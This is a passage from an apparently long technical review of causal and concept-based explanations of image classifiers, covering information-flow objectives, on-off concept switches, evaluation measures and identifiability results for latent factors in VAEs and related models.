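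The procedure requires a realistic generator, then tries to maximize the influence of a few factors. Its stopping rules leave room for interpretation. Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, had to decide for themselves when a value had stopped improving or was close enough to its target. For a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s, the procedure gave one causal factor, seven style factors and $\lambda = 0.05$ in the original study. In the replication, it gave one causal factor, nine style factors and $\lambda = 0.001$, the value at which the search started. The explanations were not significantly different. The fiftyfold difference in $\lambda$ therefore did little harm on this easy problem, but the "and" classifier shows that we can't assume the same for other problems.

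### Digits and clothes

The 3s and 8s come from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The classifier, a small convolutional network, gets 99.6% of the test images right. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues vary the causal factor, the loops of the digit open or close, turning an 8 into a 3 or the reverse, and the prediction changes too. Varying the seven style factors changes features such as the thickness and slant of the strokes, but not the prediction. The user can also encode a particular image and vary one factor at a time to see what would have to change for the prediction to be different.

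O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compare their generated images with the output of four methods that mark important pixels. Such a method can highlight the left side of a digit, but it doesn't show whether the gap in the loop or the thickness of the stroke matters there, because both involve the same pixels. A sequence of generated images can separate the two. This is an advantage, although the comparison is only by eye. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that it was hardly a comparison, since the explanations have different formats.

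For a quantitative test, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. They trained a classifier to distinguish T-shirts, dresses and coats, which it did with 95.2% accuracy, and explained it with two causal factors, four style factors and $\lambda = 0.05$. They first measured the information flow from each factor separately, which was large for the causal factors and small for the style factors. This confirms that training worked, but the measured flow is close to the quantity that training maximised.

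The second test encodes each validation image, replaces the value of each factor in turn with a random draw from the standard normal, decodes the result and checks whether the classifier still gives the right class. As a baseline, the researchers also encoded and decoded the images unchanged, since reconstruction alone can lower accuracy. Replacing either causal factor lowered accuracy considerably, while replacing a style factor made almost no difference. This is stronger evidence, because the test starts from real images and training didn't optimise accuracy. Verhoeven and colleagues reproduced the results with their own code and also ran both tests on the digit classifiers.

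However, the two tests rank the causal factors differently. As a reviewer pointed out, the second causal factor has the higher information flow, but removing the first lowers accuracy more. The published paper doesn't explain this reversal. Interactions between factors can produce one. For example, suppose there are three independent on-off factors and a classifier that outputs 1 whenever $a_2$ is on, which happens in a fifth of the images. In the other images, it outputs 1 exactly when $a_1$ and $a_3$ differ, and each of those is on half the time. The probability of a 1 is 0.6 whether $a_1$ is set on or off, so the flow from $a_1$ is zero, while the flow from $a_2$ is 0.17 bits. But redrawing $a_1$ at random changes 40% of the predictions, and redrawing $a_2$ changes only 16%.

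Removal detects $a_1$ because it leaves the other factors of each image in place. Janzing and colleagues' measure of causal strength uses a similar idea. It cuts an arrow and feeds random values into the open end, and it assigns one bit to each of the two coins that information flow misses. But the clothing explainer has only two causal factors, so its reversal may have a simpler cause. Information flow counts changes in confidence that never alter the most probable class, while accuracy ignores them. The flow calculation also draws every factor from the standard normal, whereas the removal test keeps the values that the encoder assigned to real images, which may be distributed differently. Both tests support the division into causal and style factors, but neither is reliable for ranking the causal factors.

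Information flow also limits how much of the classifier's behaviour the causal factors can leave unexplained. With three classes, $I(a;\hat Y)$ can't exceed $\log 3$, about 1.10 in natural-log units, and in the clothing experiment it reached 1.03. From this, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues derive that someone who knew only the two causal factors could predict the classifier's output with an error below 5%. The guarantee applies to generated images, so it extends to real images only as far as the generated ones resemble them. In a further experiment with a much smaller VAE (8 filters per layer instead of 64), varying the first causal factor still changed the prediction and varying the first style factor still didn't, but the generated clothes only weakly resembled the training images.

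### Is the explanation causal?

Most of the reviewers' criticism of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' paper concerned the word "causal". One reviewer argued that $a$ and $b$ have no parents in the graph, which makes interventions trivial, and that the real graph might contain hidden common causes. Another wrote that "you can never measure causality with a statistical association metric". The meta-reviewer recommended acceptance but still felt that "causality is not really needed here".

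The claim about association metrics is too strong. In a randomised trial, the association between treatment and outcome measures the effect of the treatment, because nothing else influenced who got it. The explainer's program assigns values to $a$ at random in the same sense, and then observes the effect of $a$ on the classifier's output for the generated images. The paper's reply also bases the causal reading on its modelling decisions, especially the use of independent factors.

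The first reviewer is right that the calculation would be the same without any causal vocabulary. The derivation is still useful because it shows under what condition the calculation would be wrong. But the randomisation covers only the generator's own factors, and the hidden common causes the reviewer had in mind would be among the properties of real clothes.

The same reviewer asked what guarantees that $b$ has no effect, given that Proposition 3 assumes normally distributed data. Nothing guarantees this for a neural generator, so a user has to measure the influence of the style factors after training, as in the two tests on clothing. A single factor can have zero flow and still have an effect in combination with others, so the removal test is the safer check.

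Others doubted that the method would scale to classifiers that use many features, or to inputs that are hard to generate. The replication partly supports this doubt. For the 3s and 8s, Verhoeven and colleagues needed about 1 minute to train the classifier, 5 minutes for an ordinary VAE and 34 minutes for the explainer. Most of the extra time went into the thousands of additional images needed to estimate the influence of $a$. They also tried to explain a classifier of film reviews. A text VAE alone took more than five hours to train, and when they added the influence term, no model improved on that term for more than three passes through the data. They never separated causal factors from style factors. Text VAEs are difficult to train in any case, so the failure may be due more to the VAE than to the objective.

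A user must also be able to recognise what a factor does. One reviewer called the learned factors "un-nameable", and another suspected that generated samples help mainly when people already know which differences to look for. The digit experiment can't test this suspicion, because people already know how a 3 differs from an 8. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not test their explanations on users, but they call for research into how people understand the output of such tools.

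## What if concepts are parts that tend to occur together?

Suppose a network has learned to recognise the letters A to F. It classifies an E without its bottom stroke as an F, without its middle stroke as a C, and with an added right stroke as a B. So it classifies a picture of an E as an E because the letter has a bottom stroke and a middle stroke but no right stroke. Tran and colleagues try to produce explanations of this form without concept labels.

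The causal factors of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues fit this task poorly because they are continuous and independent. A stroke is either present or absent, and the middle and bottom strokes occur together in every E. Tran and colleagues trained an explainer of this earlier type on the six letters, with ten factors, three of them causal. The most influential factor changed the bottom, middle and right strokes at once. Decreasing it turned one D into a B and another D into a C, so it was unclear what the factor stood for.

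### Switches and variants

For each concept, Tran and colleagues multiply a switch $s_i$, which is 1 or 0, by a variant $v_i$. The decoder receives the products together with shared style factors $b$, such as the slant of the whole letter:

$$\hat x = g(s_1 v_1, \dots, s_M v_M, b).$$

When a switch is off, the decoder receives a zero in that position whatever the variant is, so the length of an absent stroke can't affect the picture. The variant must stay away from zero, or a stroke that is "on" would have almost the same code as one that is "off". Its prior is therefore 0.5 plus the absolute value of a standard normal variable.

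Only the switches are meant to change the prediction. Lengthening the bottom stroke of an E or slanting the letter should leave it an E. For the six letters, Tran and colleagues used three concepts with one variant number each, plus seven style factors.

### The loss

Training minimises a loss with three parts. For $N$ training images it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \big[L_{\text{VAE}}(x) + \lambda_R L_R(x)\big] - \lambda_C\, I(s;\hat Y).$$

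$L_{\text{VAE}}$ is the usual loss of a variational autoencoder, $L_R$ penalises concepts that are hard to interpret, and the last term rewards mutual information between the switches and the prediction. The two $\lambda$s are weights.

To compute $I(s;\hat Y)$, one has to know how often each combination of switches occurs. Tran and colleagues estimate this from the encoder, by averaging its output over the training images:

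$$p^*(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \prod_{i=1}^{M} q(s_i \mid x).$$

The product treats the switches as independent within a single image, but its average over the images can still show that they correlate. In the plane pictures, if the encoder put a probability of 1 on the correct value of each switch, the average for "shape and sky" would be 0.45, because 45% of the images contain both. Independent switches would give 0.25. An uncertain encoder makes the correlation look weaker. If it put a probability of only 0.9 on each correct value, the estimate would have shape and sky agreeing in 76% of pictures, when they actually agree in 90%.

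The rest of the calculation has three steps:

1. For each of the $2^M$ settings of the switches, draw variants and style factors from their priors, decode them, run the classifier and average the class probabilities. This gives $p(\hat y \mid s)$.
2. Average these over the settings, weighted by $p^*(s)$, to get $p(\hat y)$.
3. Compute $\sum_s p^*(s)\sum_{\hat y} p(\hat y \mid s)\log\frac{p(\hat y \mid s)}{p(\hat y)}$.

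The number of settings doubles with each added concept, from 8 for three concepts to 1,048,576 for twenty, and each setting needs several decoded images. Tran and colleagues expect that a few parts will often be enough to explain a classification. For longer lists, one could sample settings by encoding random images, but the estimate would be noisier.

The weights can matter a lot. For example, a classifier might output 1 when a picture contains exactly one of shape and sky. If the switches for shape and sky were independent and each on half the time, they would give 1 bit of information about the output. With the real frequencies they give 0.47 bits, because pictures with exactly one of the two are rare. An explainer that assumed independent, evenly split switches would therefore more than double their apparent influence.

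### Two penalties

A concept can strongly influence a prediction without explaining it. For example, a switch that replaces a whole E with a D changes the prediction, but it doesn't show the user which features of the E the network responded to. Tran and colleagues therefore decode each image with a switch on and with it off, and penalise two kinds of difference between the two images. A size penalty discourages changes to many pixels. An add-only penalty discourages switches that add ink in one place while removing it in another, and it also makes "on" mean that the ink is present.

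They tested the penalties on a classifier of the handwritten digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Without the penalties, one switch turned 4s, 7s and 9s into 1s. With them, the explainer found a switch for the top stroke, which separates a 7 from a 1.

The add-only penalty also helps with a problem caused by the prior. The estimated joint distribution enters only the influence term, so $L_{\text{VAE}}$ still pulls each switch towards its own independent on-off prior. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, prove that when continuous factors correlate, a model with an independent prior can match the data perfectly only by mixing the true factors together. They also trained 4,260 models on data with known factors. In one set of 180, the training pictures showed simple objects whose size correlated strongly with the viewing angle. Even the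 model with the best disentanglement score in that set mixed size and angle in two of its learned factors.

The proof doesn't cover on-off switches, but they can also mix concepts. One example is the factor that set only whether the sky agreed with the plane shape. For letters, turning on such an "agreement" switch would add a bottom stroke to letters that have a middle stroke and remove it from letters that don't. The add-only penalty discourages this because the switch sometimes removes a stroke.

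The penalties also restrict what the explainer can find. If a network relied on the width or slant of the whole letter, no switch could represent this without changing many pixels. The add-only rule doesn't work for colour photographs, because removing an object exposes background that may be brighter than the object in some places and darker in others. Tran and colleagues describe the rule as specific to greyscale images and note that on-off concepts may not suit properties such as colour or length.

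### One switch at a time

Tran and colleagues prove that the mutual information $I(s;\hat Y)$ equals the information flow from the switches to the prediction. The proof is the same as for independent factors, with $s$ in place of $a$, and requires only that $s$ be independent of the variants and style factors. The switches can be correlated with each other to any degree, because the intervention sets all of them.

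This argument doesn't extend to one switch. If that condition holds and two switches correlate through a common cause, then

$$p(\hat y \mid do(s_1)) = \sum_{s_2} p(\hat y \mid s_1, s_2)\,p(s_2), \qquad p(\hat y \mid s_1) = \sum_{s_2} p(\hat y \mid s_1, s_2)\,p(s_2 \mid s_1).$$

Let $s_1$ be the sky and $s_2$ the plane shape, with a classifier that uses only the shape. The first sum, for the output "plane", is one half whether the sky is on or off, so the flow is zero. The second is 0.9 with sky and 0.1 without, so

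$$I(s_1;\hat Y) = 1 - \big(-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1\big) = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531 \text{ bits}.$$

Tran and colleagues give sky in pictures of planes as an example of a concept that an explainer should avoid, but their influence term doesn't exclude it. The shape switch alone provides the full 1 bit of information about this classifier's output, so adding a sky switch neither raises nor lowers the reward. If the user asks for two concepts and the classifier uses only one, the second switch has to represent something, and the sky is an obvious candidate.

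The user can still catch this afterwards by encoding a picture, flipping only the sky switch, decoding the result, and running the classifier again. If the generator has learned to draw the sky separately from the plane, the prediction won't change.

### If the class also affects the style

Tran and colleagues argue that strokes correlate because the class influences which strokes a letter has. But the class can influence style in the same way. If people write D wider than E, the intended letter is a common cause of the right stroke and the letter's width.

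Suppose half the letters have a right stroke, half are wide, the two properties agree in 90% of cases, and the classifier uses only width. The arithmetic is then the same as for the planes, with the right stroke in place of the sky. On real letters, the right stroke shares 0.531 bits with the prediction but does not influence it. Unlike with the planes, the equality can fail even for all the switches together, because width is not one of them.

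The program wouldn't report 0.531 bits, because it draws the style factors independently of the switches. With a generator that kept width and stroke separate, it would correctly report zero. But that generator would produce narrow Ds and wide Es far more often than they occur in the data. A generator could match the data better by moving some of the width into the switch, so that turning on the "right stroke" also widened the letter. Turning it on would then change the prediction, and someone looking at the pictures would probably attribute the change to the stroke.

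The two penalties discourage this because widening a letter moves many pixels and both adds and removes ink. One could also encode real letters and test whether the style factors predict the switches. If they do, the independence assumption doesn't hold for those letters.

### Letters, digits and clothes

Tran and colleagues tested the method on three collections of greyscale images: the letters A to F from EMNIST, the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 from MNIST, and T-shirts, dresses and coats from Fashion-MNIST. For the letters, the three switches corresponded to a bottom, a middle and a right stroke. The bottom stroke separated E from F and A from B. The variants changed the length of the bottom and middle strokes and the shape of the right one, while two of the style factors changed the letter's width and slant. None of these changes had much effect on the prediction.

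This is much easier to interpret than the earlier explainer's factor that altered three strokes at once. But that explainer also lacked the two penalties, and the digit experiment suggests that switches without penalties can be just as uninformative. So the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the switches.

To measure influence on real images, Tran and colleagues define the total transition effect. Take all the images that the classifier assigns to class $u$, encode them, set switch $i$ to $d$, and decode. Let $w^{i,d}_{u,v}$ be the share that the classifier now assigns to class $v$. Then

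$$\text{TTE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{u \ne v}\big(w^{i,1}_{u,v} + w^{i,0}_{u,v}\big).$$

The paper's formula omits the condition $u \ne v$ and sums over all pairs of classes. The shares for each starting class add up to 1, so with $T$ classes this sum is always $2T$, or 8 for the four digits, regardless of how the switches affect the predictions. Tran and colleagues report values that differ between runs, so they presumably left out the unchanged predictions. The corrected measure runs from 0 to $T$, as long as setting a switch to the value it already has doesn't change the prediction.

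That proviso can fail because the starting class comes from the original image and the final class from a decoded one, so a poor reconstruction can count as a transition. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues dealt with this in their removal test by including unchanged reconstructions as a baseline.

Averaging over concepts also hides switches that have no effect. In the plane example, the shape switch contributes 2 and the sky switch 0, so the total transition effect, which is their average, is 1. The transition shares for each switch are more informative than the average. Tran and colleagues draw these shares as graphs, with an arrow from one class to another wherever the share is at least 0.1.

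The measure can also miss parts that substitute for each other. Suppose half the pictures in a set show wheels, windows and doors, the other half show none of them, and a network outputs "bus" when at least two are present. The three switches together carry 1 bit of information about the prediction, but flipping any one of them doesn't change the prediction, so the total transition effect is zero.

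Tran and colleagues used the measure to test the influence term on the digits. They did ten runs for each of three settings, always with both penalties in place. Without the influence term, they failed to find switches that changed the prediction. When they computed the term with the VAE's independent prior, some runs had high estimated influence but a small total transition effect. The two measures agreed better when they used the joint distribution estimated from the encoder.

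The independent prior can mislead. Suppose two switches change the prediction only when both are on, and the encoder leaves both off in every real image. Flipping either switch alone in a real image then has no effect. But if the prior has each switch on half the time, the estimated influence is 0.81 bits, whereas using the estimated joint distribution gives zero.

These experiments are good evidence that the influence term is needed and that the estimated distribution improves it, at least for four digits. The evidence about what the switches mean is weaker. Tran and colleagues identified the strokes by looking at the generated pictures, and there is no known generator of handwriting to compare the strokes with. The bottom-stroke switch might also change something that the classifier would notice but a person wouldn't. Tran and colleagues report that the penalties made the concepts more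 consistent between runs, but they compared only the best four of ten runs, so it's unclear what a user who trained the explainer once would get.

### Later methods

*Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023), by three of the same researchers, returns to the problem of irrelevant concepts. Its method learns concepts from images and compares them with "knockoffs", artificial copies that have the same correlations with the other variables but add no information about the outcome. Selecting only concepts that clearly outperform their knockoffs limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of irrelevant concepts among those selected. In the plane example, the sky should do no better than its knockoff because it adds no information once the shape is known, but this works only if the shape is among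 the concepts.

*OCCAM* edits images without learned switches. A multimodal language model lists the parts of an image, a segmentation model finds each part, and an inpainting model paints over it. The user knows from the start what each edit should remove, so they don't have to name a factor afterwards. But the method only removes parts, so it can show that the bottom stroke of an E matters but not that the absence of a right stroke does. It also removes one part at a time, so it would miss the wheels, windows and doors of the bus.

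Without a size penalty, its results can also be hard to interpret. For one class of bird, removing "parrot", "macaw" or "plumage" lowered the classifier's confidence far more than removing "beak" or "eye". But the region for "parrot" presumably covers the whole bird, so deleting it is much like replacing a whole E with a D. The larger drop may therefore be weak evidence for the suggestion, made in a language model's summary of the results, that the classifier doesn't rely mainly on the beak and eyes.

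Tran and colleagues only estimate the dependence between concepts, while other researchers model it. Bjøru and colleagues draw arrows from one concept to another. *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) keeps the latent factors independent and draws arrows only from factors to concepts. For example, "a heart on the left" depends on shape and horizontal position, and "a heart in the top half" depends on shape and vertical position. Both concepts depend on shape, so they can correlate without an arrow between them. Sinha and colleagues tested this on synthetic images with known factors, so the results can be checked against the true factors, which isn't possible with handwriting. However, they also used labels for those factors in training, and their model makes its own predictions from the concepts, so it doesn't explain an existing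 classifier.

Letters such as E and F, which differ in a single stroke, are especially useful for finding that stroke. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, build a similar idea into a method for language models. They assume that, for every concept, changing that concept alone can switch the model from one type of behaviour to another. In their example, a model reads short biographies and judges whether each person has a six-figure salary. Its answer depends on gender only for people in middle-income occupations, so changing gender alone switches the model between two of its behaviours.

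They prove that this assumption, together with a simple form for the link between concepts and behaviour, determines the concepts up to order and scale. In synthetic tests with two known concepts, the learned concepts had a mean correlation of 0.91 to 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.60 to 0.81 for two similar methods without the assumption. But they built the synthetic data to satisfy the assumption, and acknowledge that the assumption can't be verified in their case study of why a real language model refuses requests.

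## Can the true latent factors be recovered from data?

Goyal, Daumé and colleagues' proof that their assumptions determine the concepts is a result about identifiability. Latent factors are identifiable if every model that meets the stated assumptions and fits the data has the same factors, apart from harmless changes such as a different order or unit of measurement. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, write the strictest version, which allows no changes at all, as

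$$p_\theta(x) = p_{\theta'}(x) \text{ for all } x \;\Longrightarrow\; \theta = \theta',$$

where $\theta$ stands for the whole model, including the generator and the distribution of its latent factors. Training a VAE brings $p_\theta(x)$ close to the distribution of the real images. If the model isn't identifiable even in the looser sense, a perfect fit doesn't tell us whether the learned factors are the ones that produced the images, and collecting more images doesn't help.

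### Turning two factors by 45°

Suppose a generator $g$ draws handwritten digits from two independent standard normal factors, stroke thickness $z_1$ and slant $z_2$. Define two new factors by

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Each is normal with mean 0 and variance $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. Their covariance is $\tfrac12(\mathrm{Var}\,z_2 - \mathrm{Var}\,z_1) = 0$, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So the new pair has exactly the same distribution as the old one. A second generator can undo the turn before drawing:

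$$g'(z_1', z_2') = g\!\left(\frac{z_1' - z_2'}{\sqrt 2},\, \frac{z_1' + z_2'}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

It produces every digit with the same probability as $g$, so no one could tell from any collection of digits which of the two generators had produced it. But raising $z_1'$ by 1 raises both stroke thickness and slant by 0.71.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove a much more general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible transformations preserve the joint distribution while making every new factor depend on every old one. If the factors aren't normal, one can stretch each into a standard normal variable, rotate them, and then reverse the stretching. The stretching is nonlinear, but a neural generator can undo it as easily as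 it can undo the rotation.

The theorem doesn't cover on-off switches, because they have no density, but they have a similar problem. If two independent switches are each on half the time, replacing one of them with the "agreement" switch described earlier gives a pair with the same distribution.

Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility of recovering the true factors in practice, but conclude that a method needs inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others, and that these must suit the data.

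### What this means for learned causal factors

Rotating the causal factors among themselves changes neither term of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' objective. The vector $a$ carries the same information about the prediction after the rotation, because each version can be computed from the other, and the images stay the same. So with two or more causal factors, the stated objective determines at most the space they span.

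This matters when someone interprets the factors individually. If both latent factors of the earlier classifier with a straight boundary are in the causal group, their joint information flow to the prediction is 0.54 bits at any rotation. When one factor is perpendicular to the boundary, its own flow is 0.54 bits and the other's is 0. After a 45° rotation, each has a flow of 0.21 bits. A user of the first explainer would conclude that the classifier relies on one property, and a user of the second that it relies equally on two, although both explainers have the same objective value.

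O'Shaughnessy and colleagues mention a variant that sums the influence of the single factors, $\sum_i I(a_i;\hat Y)$, which does depend on the rotation. In the example it is 0.54 bits for the first orientation and 0.42 for the second, so training would lead to the first. But the resulting axes are those the classifier responds to, which may not be the true latent factors. If the classifier responds to the sum of thickness and slant, training would favor one factor that changes both.

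The objection doesn't undermine the method's main aim, which is to separate what the classifier uses from what it ignores, because a rotation that mixes $a$ with $b$ generally changes $I(a;\hat Y)$. The explainer for 3s and 8s has only one causal factor, so there is no other causal factor to mix it with. The explainer for clothes has two, and the objective alone gives no reason to treat either as a separate property of clothes.

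### Why a VAE can still prefer some axes

VAEs often learn recognisable factors, which is surprising if their objective ignores rotation. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, attribute this to the encoder's diagonal covariance matrix. For each image, the usual encoder returns a normal distribution with a mean and a separate noise level for every factor, so it can't represent correlated noise. If two factors have different noise levels, rotating them by 45° makes their noise correlate. The training loss therefore changes with the rotation even though the generated images don't.

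To see which axes training prefers, consider their example of a decoder that turns two factors into three pixel values:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (4x + y,\; -3x + y,\; 5x - y).$$

Noise in $x$ adds $4^2 + 3^2 + 5^2 = 50$ times its variance to the squared reconstruction error, while noise in $y$ adds only 3 times its variance. The KL term limits the total precision, so the encoder minimizes the error by giving most of that precision to $x$. If we hold the product of the two noise variances at 1, the smallest possible error is $2\sqrt{50 \cdot 3} \approx 24.5$. After a 45° rotation, the two weights are 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error is 52.4. The best rotation makes the two factors' effects on the pixels perpendicular and lowers the error to 23.2.

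Rolínek and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of the training problem, every optimum has this perpendicular form near each image. Locally, the VAE then behaves like principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the most variable direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They also gave the encoder a full covariance matrix in an experiment on dSprites, a set of drawings of simple shapes with known factors. The disentanglement score, which is 1 when each true factor has its own learned factor, fell from 0.33 to 0.12.

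So the claim that every rotation is equally good for a VAE fails when the encoder is diagonal. But a diagonal encoder favours directions of large variance, which match the true factors only in some datasets. In the plane pictures, shape and sky have a correlation of 0.8. If they change separate pixels equally strongly, the direction of greatest variance is plane and sky appearing together, and the second is one appearing without the other, so the encoder would favour these mixtures over the true factors.

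Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested how much VAEs depend on the variance in standard datasets, which happens to suit them. They altered the images slightly, preserving the true factors but changing the variance a little. The leading VAE methods then failed to separate the factors, while a non-VAE method did as well as before.

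Even on unaltered data, the results are unreliable. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six VAE methods, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. The seed and the regularisation strength seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended study of more than 14,000 models, reached the same conclusion.

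The first study is also relevant to the suggestion that stronger pressure towards independence would make O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' graph more valid. Locatello and colleagues found that, in most of the methods, stronger regularisation made factors sampled from the encoder's noisy distributions less correlated. But the means of those distributions, which researchers normally use as an image's code, generally became more correlated. The exception was a method that directly penalises correlation between the means.

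### Side variables and interventions

One way to rule out rotations is to observe a side variable $u$, such as a class label or the time of a recording, along with each image. Khemakhem and colleagues assume that $u$ changes the distribution of the factors and that the factors are independent given $u$.

Suppose thickness has variance 4 and slant has variance 1 in one group of digits. After the 45° rotation, the two new factors each have variance 2.5 in that group, and their covariance is −1.5. They are not independent given $u$, which violates the assumption, so we can reject the rotated model.

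The theorem also requires that different factor values never produce the same noise-free image and that each factor's distribution belong to a standard family, such as the normal. If both the mean and the variance of every factor change with $u$ in sufficiently varied ways, each learned factor is a function of exactly one true factor. The learned factors may still be in a different order from the true ones, and the scale of each may be stretched nonlinearly. For $n$ such factors, the proof needs at least $2n + 1$ values of $u$.

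If the factors are normally distributed and only their means differ between groups, the rotation remains possible. A group with mean thickness 3 and mean slant 0 has means 2.1 and −2.1 after the rotation, and the rotated factors are still independent.

These conditions are hard to meet when explaining image classifiers. With the ten digit classes as $u$, the theorem covers at most four factors. Using the classifier's own prediction as $u$ may violate the conditions, because the prediction is an effect of the factors, and conditioning on a common effect can make its causes dependent. For example, if a classifier outputs yes exactly when two features are both present, then any image it labels no that has one feature must lack the other. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew a claim that their theorem extends to discrete observations after finding an error in the proof, although their experiments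 suggest that recovery may be possible there too.

Interventions on the factors provide stronger information. Suppose an intervention changes only the distribution of thickness in a second collection of digits. Even if only the mean moves, from 0 to 3, two factors must change in the rotated model, so we can reject that model if we know that the intervention affected just one. But if there are more factors, slant and size can still be rotated together unless someone intervenes on at least one of them. In general, this argument therefore needs interventions on all the factors but one, and even then it doesn't determine their order or sign.

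*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) reports that most recent identifiability results use interventional data, and that most guarantees in the field require about as many datasets as there are latent factors. An explainer's program can produce interventional data only about its own generator. To get such data about the factors behind real photographs, someone has to change the scene and take another picture, or find data in which an event has already changed it.

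### Concepts inside a trained network

Instead of training a new generator, one can look for concepts in the activations of the network under study. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, assume that the activations $e$ are a linear mixture of the true factors, $e = Dz$, where $D$ is an invertible matrix. This excludes the nonlinear stretching in Locatello and colleagues' construction, so uniqueness becomes easier to prove. They consider four methods, each of which leaves only the order and scale of the factors undetermined if its assumptions hold:

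| Method | Assumption about the factors | Assumption about their effects |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Perpendicular directions in the activations |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, at most one of them normal | None beyond the linear mixture |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | None | Each factor changes separate pixels |
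| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | None | Perpendicular effects on the pixels, with relative strengths that vary between images |

ICA works because rotating independent factors that aren't normally distributed generally makes them dependent. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, then after a 45° rotation each new factor is zero exactly when the other isn't, so the two are dependent even though they are uncorrelated.

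DMA and IMA are more useful for concepts that occur together, because they rely on how the factors change the picture rather than how often they coincide. A plane and the sky around it occupy mostly separate pixels, so DMA might separate them despite their correlation. It would be less suitable for age and grey hair, since both affect the hair's pixels. IMA's extra condition excludes cases such as a sky divided into left and right halves, which could be described equally well as upper and lower halves.

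DMA and IMA also require an encoder that keeps information about every factor and whose output doesn't change when the input changes in ways no factor could cause. This is a strong requirement for a classifier, which can discard information irrelevant to its task. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that images in practice rarely meet their conditions exactly.

Rajendran and colleagues reduce the requirements by trying to recover only the concepts a user cares about. They define a concept as a direction $w$ in the latent space, so an image with latent factors $z$ has the concept value $v = w \cdot z$. The user needs an ordinary collection of images and several filtered collections, such as one of images that look dark red. The filtering is imprecise, so in a collection meant for value $c$, an image with value $v$ has a weight proportional to $\exp(-(v - c)^2 / 2\sigma^2)$.

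We can see why this works by comparing two collections filtered for the same concept at the values $c_1$ and $c_2$. The distribution of the original images cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

$$\frac{c_1 - c_2}{\sigma^2}\, v + \text{constant}.$$

A classifier that perfectly distinguishes the two collections has therefore learned the concept value, up to shift and scale. This holds even if the concept correlates with others in the original images, provided that the filter responds to this concept alone. In the earlier TCAV example, the "sky" direction tilted towards plane shape because the network's layer contained only a noisy record of the sky. Rajendran and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the image determines the latent factors exactly.

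In general, $n$ concepts need $n + 2$ datasets, including the unfiltered one. For example, seven datasets can be enough to recover five concepts from a latent space with 1,000 factors, and nobody has to record which concepts each filter used. The theorem determines the concepts up to order, shift and scale but leaves the rest of the latent space undetermined, so it can't show that a list of concepts is complete.

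### Concepts as effects of their parts

Kong and colleagues obtain uniqueness from the structure of a hierarchy in which higher concepts are effects of their parts. Their central condition is that, for each part, some set of higher concepts has that part in common and no other. For instance, "bicycle" and "car" might both include wheels but share no other part. The true graph must meet this condition, and a rival model may not give any concept more parts than the true model does. They call the preference for the sparsest graph that fits the data "causal minimality".

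The proof starts from text paired with the images, which serves as the side variable:

1. Changing one word of the text changes the distribution of a block of visual concepts. If the changes are varied enough, the data determine this block as a whole, though not the concepts within it.
2. Where the blocks for two words overlap, the data also determine the overlap. With enough different blocks, repeated intersections isolate single concepts.
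3. The concepts found this way take over the role of the text for the level below, and so on down to the image.

The order of the concepts at each level and an invertible rescaling of each one remain undetermined. Parts that always occur together are learned as a single concept. Kong and colleagues give the example of a knight and a horse, which can be learned separately only from data in which one sometimes appears without the other.

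Their experiments use image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which start from noise and remove it step by step. At three of the steps, they train sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations with only a few active features at a time. A causal discovery algorithm then connects features at different steps. Switching off the most active feature at an early, noisy step changed the final image far more than doing so near the end, as one would expect if early features represent broader concepts.

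They also varied the number of features that may be active at once, using 100 generated images of pandas. With 10 active features, the image regions of different features overlapped by 9% on average and together covered 48% of the picture. With 100 active features, the overlap rose to 23% and coverage fell to 37%. With 4, coverage was 26%.

These results support the hierarchy and the usefulness of some sparsity, but don't test uniqueness. Strengthening a rotated mixture of two concepts would also change the image, so successful steering can't show that a feature is a single true factor. Kong and colleagues report no test on images with known factors. Their autoencoder also doesn't fully match their theorem. For one generator, Flux.1-Schnell, it has 12,288 features for activations of 3,072 numbers. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) lists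 such dictionaries, with more concepts than dimensions in the data, as a topic for future research because most existing theory assumes the opposite.

### Recovery scores

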